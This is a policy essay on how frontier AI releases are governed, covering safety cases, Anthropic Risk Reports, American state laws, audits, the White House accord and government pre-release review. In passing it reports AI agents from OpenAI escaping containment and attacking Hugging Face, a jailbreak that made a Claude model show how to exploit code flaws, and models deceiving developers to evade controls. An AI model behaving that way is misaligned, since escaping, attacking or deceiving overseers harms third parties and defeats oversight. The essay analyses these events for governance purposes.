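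On 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. Around the start of December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide rule. As OpenAI described it, companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a specified capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show they could still monitor what their models were doing. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal did not say who would enforce the limits.

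### How far Anthropic's Risk Reports are safety cases

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of what a safety case needs. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and the company has been willing to publish evidence against itself. In principle, an inadequate report can also stop a release that depends on it.

A safety case covers a stated use of a model in a stated setting, while a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models at once. Deciding whether 75 organisations should have Red Team Access to a Mythos model requires a narrower argument than a Risk Report provides. Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for hacking, the main danger of that access, so a Risk Report can meet the policy's requirements without addressing it.

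The power to reject a report is also weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both judge the report and decide on the release, while outside reviewers can only comment. A stronger arrangement would give someone with no stake in the launch the power to send the report back.

In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should be a clear and checkable argument, ideally for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its discussion of Mythos Preview fell short of this ideal because it rated the risk from misalignment only in words. The ratings show whether the risk is rising or falling, but not how far it would have to rise before Anthropic withdrew the model. Readers could more easily challenge a numerical estimate, even a rough one with a wide margin of error.

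### Where safety cases go wrong

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

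Engineers call this "paper safety". People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and an AI company with a launch date faces the same temptation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases has bad effects on how developers reason, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but the Nimrod engineers did not follow good practice even though their industry knew what it was.

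To catch mistakes in a safety case, a company can have someone write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have recommended reviewing the two together. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is a weak reason for AI companies to avoid them, since a critic with time and access can find mistakes that the safety case's writers missed. OpenAI's written dissent serves much the same purpose. Its value will depend on whether people can write one without damaging their careers, and on how often a dissent stops a run.

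A more basic difficulty is that the evidence about frontier models is poor and soon out of date. If OpenAI had written a safety case for its long-task model just before staff began using it, the case would have relied on tests that missed the model's failures. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, so a company can't be confident that it has listed every danger.

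A safety case can't make weak evidence strong, but a company can narrow what the case claims. It can limit the case to one version of the model, a small group of users and a few months, after which the case expires unless someone renews it. If the evidence supports releasing the model to only 50 users, the company knows it isn't ready to release it to 50,000. Safety cases do harm when a company treats a finished case as settled, or when a regulator accepts a long document in place of a convincing one.

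Even a sound safety case covers only one developer's decisions. ARI points out that dangerous abilities also spread through published research, distillation and other companies' open-weight releases, which that developer doesn't control. It concludes that safety cases are necessary but probably not sufficient.

The way a company words its top claim can make this problem worse. In the illustration, the company counts only attacks that would not have happened without its model. If a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers would have less use for the company's model, and the company's estimate of added risk would fall. The company could then justify wider access just as the world became more dangerous. A safety case should therefore also report the total risk from models of that kind, so that the reviewer can see whether a lower estimate comes from better safeguards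 or from a rival's careless release.

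## Which conditions should the law set, and who should check them?

A safety case needs a limit on the risk and a reviewer who can reject the argument. If the company supplies both, it decides how much danger other people should accept from its product, and then decides whether it has kept to that limit. A law can hand some of these decisions to outsiders, but no single outsider is good at all of them, because governing a release involves four different jobs:

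- setting the acceptable level of risk;
- writing the tests that show whether a model is within it;
- checking the company's claims about its model and safeguards;
- enforcing the result.

### Matching the jobs to the bodies

The simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses, for example, raises a political question about how much extra cybercrime a country should tolerate in exchange for better software, and a statistical question about whether ten runs of the test are enough. Somebody also needs access to the company's systems to find out whether it tested the model it is about to sell, and somebody needs the legal power to hold the model back if it turns out to be too dangerous.

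| Body | Expertise | Independence from the company | Speed | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The most | None | Days | Its board and shareholders; courts, if it breaks a law |
| Standards body | High, if companies send their engineers | Partial, for the same reason | Often years | Its members |
| Independent auditor | High, but few people have it | Partial, if the company pays | Weeks | Its clients, and a regulator if one supervises it |
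| Regulator | Depends on whom it can afford to hire | High, though politicians can lean on it | Months, or hours with emergency powers | The government and the courts |
| Legislature | Low | High, though companies lobby it | Years | Voters |

A legislature should set the acceptable level of risk, because many of the people a catastrophe would hurt never chose to use the model, and voters can at least remove legislators who set the level badly. But a legislature is too slow to settle the details. New York's governor signed an AI safety act in December 2025, the state rewrote it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Meanwhile, companies released Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. So a legislature should set the limit in general terms and let a regulator turn it into figures and revise them.

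Companies' engineers have to help write the tests, because they know the models best, but a standards body or government institute should have the final say over the wording and the pass mark. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could start auditing companies against a common minimum threshold now. Enforcing such a threshold would require an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences.

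Independent auditors are well suited to checking whether companies meet the conditions, but a government institute has to do any checks that involve state secrets, such as details of how to build a weapon. A regulator or a court should enforce the conditions, because a company should be able to appeal against an order that forces it to give up a product.

Countries seem less ready for checking than for the other three jobs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

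### What the law requires before a release

A law sets a real condition for release if it bars a company from releasing a model until the risk is low enough. A disclosure law only requires the company to publish information. The American state laws are mostly disclosure laws, but they also require a company to follow its own framework.

| Law | Condition for release | Internal use | Maximum penalty | In force |
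|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The company must judge the risk acceptable by its own criteria; the European Commission can intervene | Covers the development of models meant for the European market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | None beyond the company's own framework; a report by the time of release | Yes | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
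| New York, RAISE Act | The same, and the company must have registered | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York | Yes | The same as New York | Registration in January 2027; framework and yearly audit in January 2028 |

The European Union comes closest to setting a real condition on release. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter calls for a safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. A company that follows the chapter must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead only if the model meets them. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the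 model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has searched and found none.

So European companies, too, choose how much risk to accept. The difference is that the Commission can intervene if it disagrees. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But it doesn't approve models beforehand, so a company can release one before any dispute about its risks is settled. The Act covers models on the European market, so a model that a company builds only for its own use may fall outside it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could be an example.

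Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that exceed its computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must follow their published frameworks and, by the time they deploy a new model, publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can comply without using outside evaluators if they disclose that they used none.

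SB 53 defines release better than Anthropic's policy, which left people arguing over whether a release to selected partners was "public". Under the California law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release like Project Glasswing therefore counts as deployment. The exception could still cause arguments about pilot users, who often do real work with a model while they evaluate it.

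The law also applies to internal use. The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that the model gets around oversight. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. The company can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the office, whereas in New York the state office must agree to the schedule.

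The rules on reporting incidents are weaker than they look because they define incidents narrowly. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but the term covers only a death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is reported to have been hurt, would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use the same definition.

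The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It adds an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules without a new law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

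California and New York both considered making release conditional on a model's risk, but neither kept the condition. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It would also have required outside audits and created a new state agency. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In New York, the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The 2026 rewrite repealed that version. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million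 to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

These fines are small for the companies concerned. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the EU Act would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company earns in under half an hour. A company that broke several rules could pay more, and a public lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine, but the fine alone would not deter it from releasing a valuable model.

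### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Suppose two companies each have a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack. One company's framework promises not to release such a model without filters that block 95% of dangerous requests. The other's promises to "consider appropriate safeguards", which the company does. Both companies then release their models with filters that block 80%. The public faces the same danger from both, but only the first company has violated SB 53, because it broke its promise.

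A law like this penalises precision, so a company's lawyers will advise it to write "may" where its safety staff would have written "will". Many companies' frameworks were already full of such phrases before the law took effect.

A company can also change its promises. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. The text is unclear on whether the change applies before it is published. A court might hold the company to the version still on its website. If not, the company could drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

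Someone then has to find out that the company broke its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also lists the lack of an audit requirement and of a dedicated regulator among the law's main gaps. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives neither the power to enter a company or test a model.

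Defenders of the law say it was never meant to do all this. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 published in November, explains that regulating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Public bodies verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

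This is a good argument for having passed SB 53 in 2025, when nobody could have written a sensible test for Astra. The law also does more than require disclosure. It bars companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, and from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers. But so far California relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves call the law a first step, and write that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

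How detailed a framework has to be may be the most important choice they leave to California, because detail makes a promise enforceable. If the state required every framework to name a trigger value, a required safeguard and the result that safeguard must achieve, the company in the example could no longer write "consider" in place of a commitment. The company could still choose low standards, so the state would also need to set a minimum.

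California may be moving that way. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

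That would take three of the four jobs away from the company. The state would set and enforce the standards, and independent testers would do the checking. But a shutdown order can't withdraw published weights, so for open-weight models the law would have to rely entirely on testing before release. These are only recommendations, and the last California bill with a comparable condition was vetoed.

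### Could federal law replace the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI, but SB 53 took effect three weeks later and Illinois passed its law in July 2026. As of mid-November 2026, no federal statute had replaced California's rules, and the state was still planning to extend them.

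OpenAI and Anthropic both want national rules. OpenAI called for mandatory ones in September, and around the same time a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the bill. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow. He conceded that the draft should make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and require companies to be able to shut down a model. thezvi replies that the federal standard in the draft was not very strong.

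If Congress overrides state law before it sets a federal standard, neither will apply to companies in the meantime. Illinois has a useful safeguard against a smaller version of this problem. It allows a company to follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### Who pays the checkers, and what can they see?

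Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Other outside reviewers check a company by agreement with it.

| Checker | Who pays | What it can see | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to show it | No |
| METR | Mainly donors | What the company agrees to show it | No |
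| Embedded evaluators | Usually the company, under a contract | Daily work inside the company, on terms the company sets | Only if the company has promised to stop |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The company | Unredacted documents, under security rules | No |
| White House accord auditor | The company | Not specified | No |

A checker that doesn't need the company's money can still need its cooperation. For example, OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigators examined after the Hugging Face attack. An institute or charity that publishes an embarrassing report might not be invited to test the next model.

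Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, points out that paid evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) includes her remarks and reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

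California's laws deal with who may call themselves an AI auditor. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law by itself requires a frontier company to hire an auditor, but they had to come before any such requirement, which would achieve little if anyone could claim to be an auditor.

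Illinois, by contrast, started with an audit requirement. Under the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read these versions on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

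These are sensible terms, but the audit has three weaknesses. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act and its own framework, so a company with a vague framework can get a perfect result. The state is entitled to see only the redacted report, so the body that enforces the law may know less than the auditor. The audit is also annual. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, among others. An auditor who arrived in December would be checking decisions about models that customers had already used for months.

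The company also picks the auditor, and a ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop it from picking a more lenient one next year. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of public companies. AI auditing has no such board. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their acts. A state could use the same charge to pay auditors and choose which auditor checks each company.

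The best reason to embed evaluators inside a company is that they can notice problems earlier. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, on whether OpenAI's models act covertly against the company, is an early example. An embedded evaluator can follow a model from training to release and see things that no document records. Such an evaluator might have questioned the messages between OpenAI's agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

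The same closeness is a risk, because evaluators who share an office with a model's developers for a year may start to share their assumptions. The company can also end the arrangement. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. Requiring evaluators to send serious findings to a regulator at the same time as the company would also help, because it would make it much harder for a manager to withhold them.

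Every arrangement faces a shortage of qualified people. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives companies' safety reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But if the same few dozen people write the rules, work for the companies and check the results, formal independence won't guarantee much. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors and build what they need.

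AI Central's newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that OpenAI's agents escaped because of engineering decisions about containment, which proposals for audits and embedded evaluators don't address. This is a fair warning about what an audit should cover. An auditor who only reads policies will miss a badly configured test environment, so audits should include attempts to break out of one. The newsletter also suggests that the large companies support rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The state laws largely avoid this problem because their heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue.

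### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

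This design resembles the way banks and listed companies manage risk, and Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* considers the external evaluation its most interesting feature. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write, and the accord has no equivalent rules. It leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also has no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

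The committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States may accept a company's promises only if they are effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee applies this test to the accord. The official notes that the signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief.

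The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord, arguing that voluntary commitments can adapt as models change and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. That is possible, but vague promises present the same difficulty here as under SB 53.

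The companies have since become a little more specific. According to CNA (2026), the White House announced after a meeting between the companies and administration officials on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, which is an improvement on September. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The companies have also still not agreed on what happens if an auditor reports that a model isn't safe to release.

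### Private verification or a licence

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, made the best-known case for relying on private checkers soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* rejects both a free-for-all and a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. He argues that one agency could hardly understand the many kinds of risk a general-purpose technology carries, that both the AI industry and its opponents would put the agency under political pressure, and that licensing would give a few officials too much power over a technology the whole economy will depend on.

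He proposes national transparency rules, government testing for national security risks, and a network of private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would inspect the largest developers to see whether their claims about safeguards are true, and could answer officials' questions.

Private organisations do have advantages. They can hire specialists quickly and pay them well, several of them can examine the same model, and a company that distrusts one can ask for another. A mistake by one of them doesn't bind the whole industry.

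But much of Ball's case against a licensing agency also applies to his alternative, private inspectors. They would face the same wide range of risks as an agency. They might escape political pressure, but would come under commercial pressure from the companies that hire them. The argument about scope is also weaker against a narrow licence, because an agency that had to approve only a model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons wouldn't need to understand everything else the model could do.

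The larger gap is that verification covers only one of the four jobs. An inspector can confirm what share of dangerous requests a company's safeguards stop, but can't decide for the public whether that share is enough. The inspector also can't do anything if the company agrees that the share is too low but releases the model anyway. Ball's fear of concentrated power is harder to dismiss, since a government that can block a release could use that power against a company it dislikes.

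Anthropic's draft bill combined the two approaches. As Cimino described it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, but would have to support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. A judge could refuse if the case was weak or looked political. A company could release a model without waiting for permission, which answers part of Ball's objection.

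The plan would be much less useful if a company published its model's weights before the court heard the case. For releases of weights, a law would have to give the evaluator time to report and the government time to object while the company still had the only copy.

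## Should a government approve each release?

Anthropic's draft bill would require the US government to get a judge's agreement to block a model. In the summer of 2026, the government kept two companies' models off the general market on its own authority, although no law required companies to ask permission before a release. These events are the best test so far of government approval.

### What the government did in 2026

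The White House objected to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview before it had any formal process for reviewing models, and then drafted one. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), President Trump rejected an early version with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day review, Executive Order 14409. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier.

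On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The department used its power to impose export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing access from everyone, and that the government knew this.

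The department acted because of a jailbreak, apparently after a tip from another company. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days, which would mean it ended around 1 July. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had checked.

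OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was not public, and organisations had no way to apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

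The order called for a review framework by 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to read a draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. An official soon described the framework as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

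### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", but must first consult several other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

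The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners". This period comes before the release to partners, not before public release as press accounts often say, and for a restricted release the difference is large. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. If that means three weeks, a full 30-day review would have had to start in mid-February, before most of Anthropic's own staff could use the model, and agencies would have been testing a version that Anthropic was still changing.

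The order also provides for the government and the developer to choose the early partners together. It contains no procedure for rejecting a model, and under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be designated if it was bad at hacking.

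The public knows the framework only through leaks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies can voluntarily submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, and that the framework leaves out open models. Semafor relayed a Politico report that the framework covers only US developers' top products.

Leaving out open models is a serious gap because a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. A voluntary American process would never have covered the best Chinese open models, as one lobbyist told Axios, but it could have covered open models from American companies.

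### Is it a licence?

A voluntary review works like a licence if companies expect to be punished for going ahead without it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls created this expectation. Ten days after disclaiming any licensing, the government forced a company's models off the market. Two weeks later, a rival accepted limits it had not wanted and waited for clearance before its general release.

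This is partly a guess about OpenAI's motives, and two interventions are little evidence of a system. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. If so, it is harder on companies than a formal licence would be, because applicants for one can at least find out what to prepare.

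Defenders of the process can argue that agencies with early access could detect flaws and routes to misuse before the public has the model, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Advance warning would also help the clearinghouse that the order sets up to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Defenders can add that a 30-day review is a third as long as the one Trump rejected.

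Semafor offers the best defence of the secrecy. It argues that the government is hiding very little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

That is a good reason to keep test results secret, but not the rules. De Mooy points out that the US has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that bring a model under review and keep the test tasks secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

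### The case for approval

A company that approves its own model keeps the revenue, while people outside the company bear much of the risk. Transformer therefore argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, and calls it ironic that the June intervention resembled what Anthropic and other safety advocates had long asked for.

Approval also deals with careless rivals better than a company's own promises can, because a rule can hold every American developer to the same standard, though it does nothing about foreign developers.

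Governments also know things that companies and private auditors don't, such as which techniques foreign spies are using. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Even De Mooy, a critic of the current process, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

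None of this requires the government to approve every release. American regulators approve new medicines before sale, but for cars they set standards and run crash tests, and carmakers certify their own vehicles. The car system relies on recalls, so it could work for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but not for published weights.

### The case against approval

#### Political favour

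A government that can hold back a model can use that power to favor its political allies and harm its opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election, denies the Democrats the same status, and keeps both decisions secret.

Anthropic had reason to worry, because in February the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls, and the jailbreak could explain the controls on security grounds. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the same administration, said he could not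 tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Without a published standard, the government could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

People outside government can also influence the process. David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to postpone the order after leaving his post as White House AI czar. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period was 30 days.

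#### Delay

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The effect of a delay depends on how far ahead the developer is. A company three months ahead of an unreviewed rival would lose a third of its lead to a 30-day wait. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) argues that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year, so a ban on one model at best delays the problem. A delay can still help if defenders use the time to repair software.

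So far the delays have been short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. The Fable shutdown did more damage relative to its length because customers had already built the model into their work and had no warning. A planned wait before release does not interrupt anyone's work, even if it lasts longer.

#### Advantage to incumbents

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the secret framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published. The disadvantage for small developers is limited while the framework covers only the top models. The secrecy would matter more to a newcomer that caught up, because the newcomer would have to meet rules its rivals had known for months.

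The same problem affects customers. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August, chosen by unpublished criteria. A security firm on that list could test its products with a model that its competitors couldn't buy.

#### Free speech

An official who can block a release, and with it a company's revenue, can ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute worries that concessions that at first serve the public could become a tool for restricting speech. The administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI", so an official could plausibly ask for changes to a model's political answers.

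American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before publication. They have not settled how far this protects AI models. Computer code and the text people write with a model have a stronger claim to protection than the weights. Even for speech, courts have accepted some permit systems with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a brief, fixed period and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge must rule promptly. A law on model approval would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had the same safeguards.

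#### The wrong target

Approving each release would also miss harm that starts inside a company. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face three days after the administration cleared GPT-5.6, but the main model involved would never have come up for approval.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could cover a company's training and internal tests. It could also be combined with a narrow approval rule, since regularly inspecting a company doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe to sell.

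### The federal testing centre

An approval process also needs people who can judge a model. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

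Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among the president's advisers. No law requires companies or agencies to act on the centre's findings.

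The order made the centre's position less clear. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the benchmark, yet it imposed the export controls. Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were annoyed that a new group would do work the centre was already doing.

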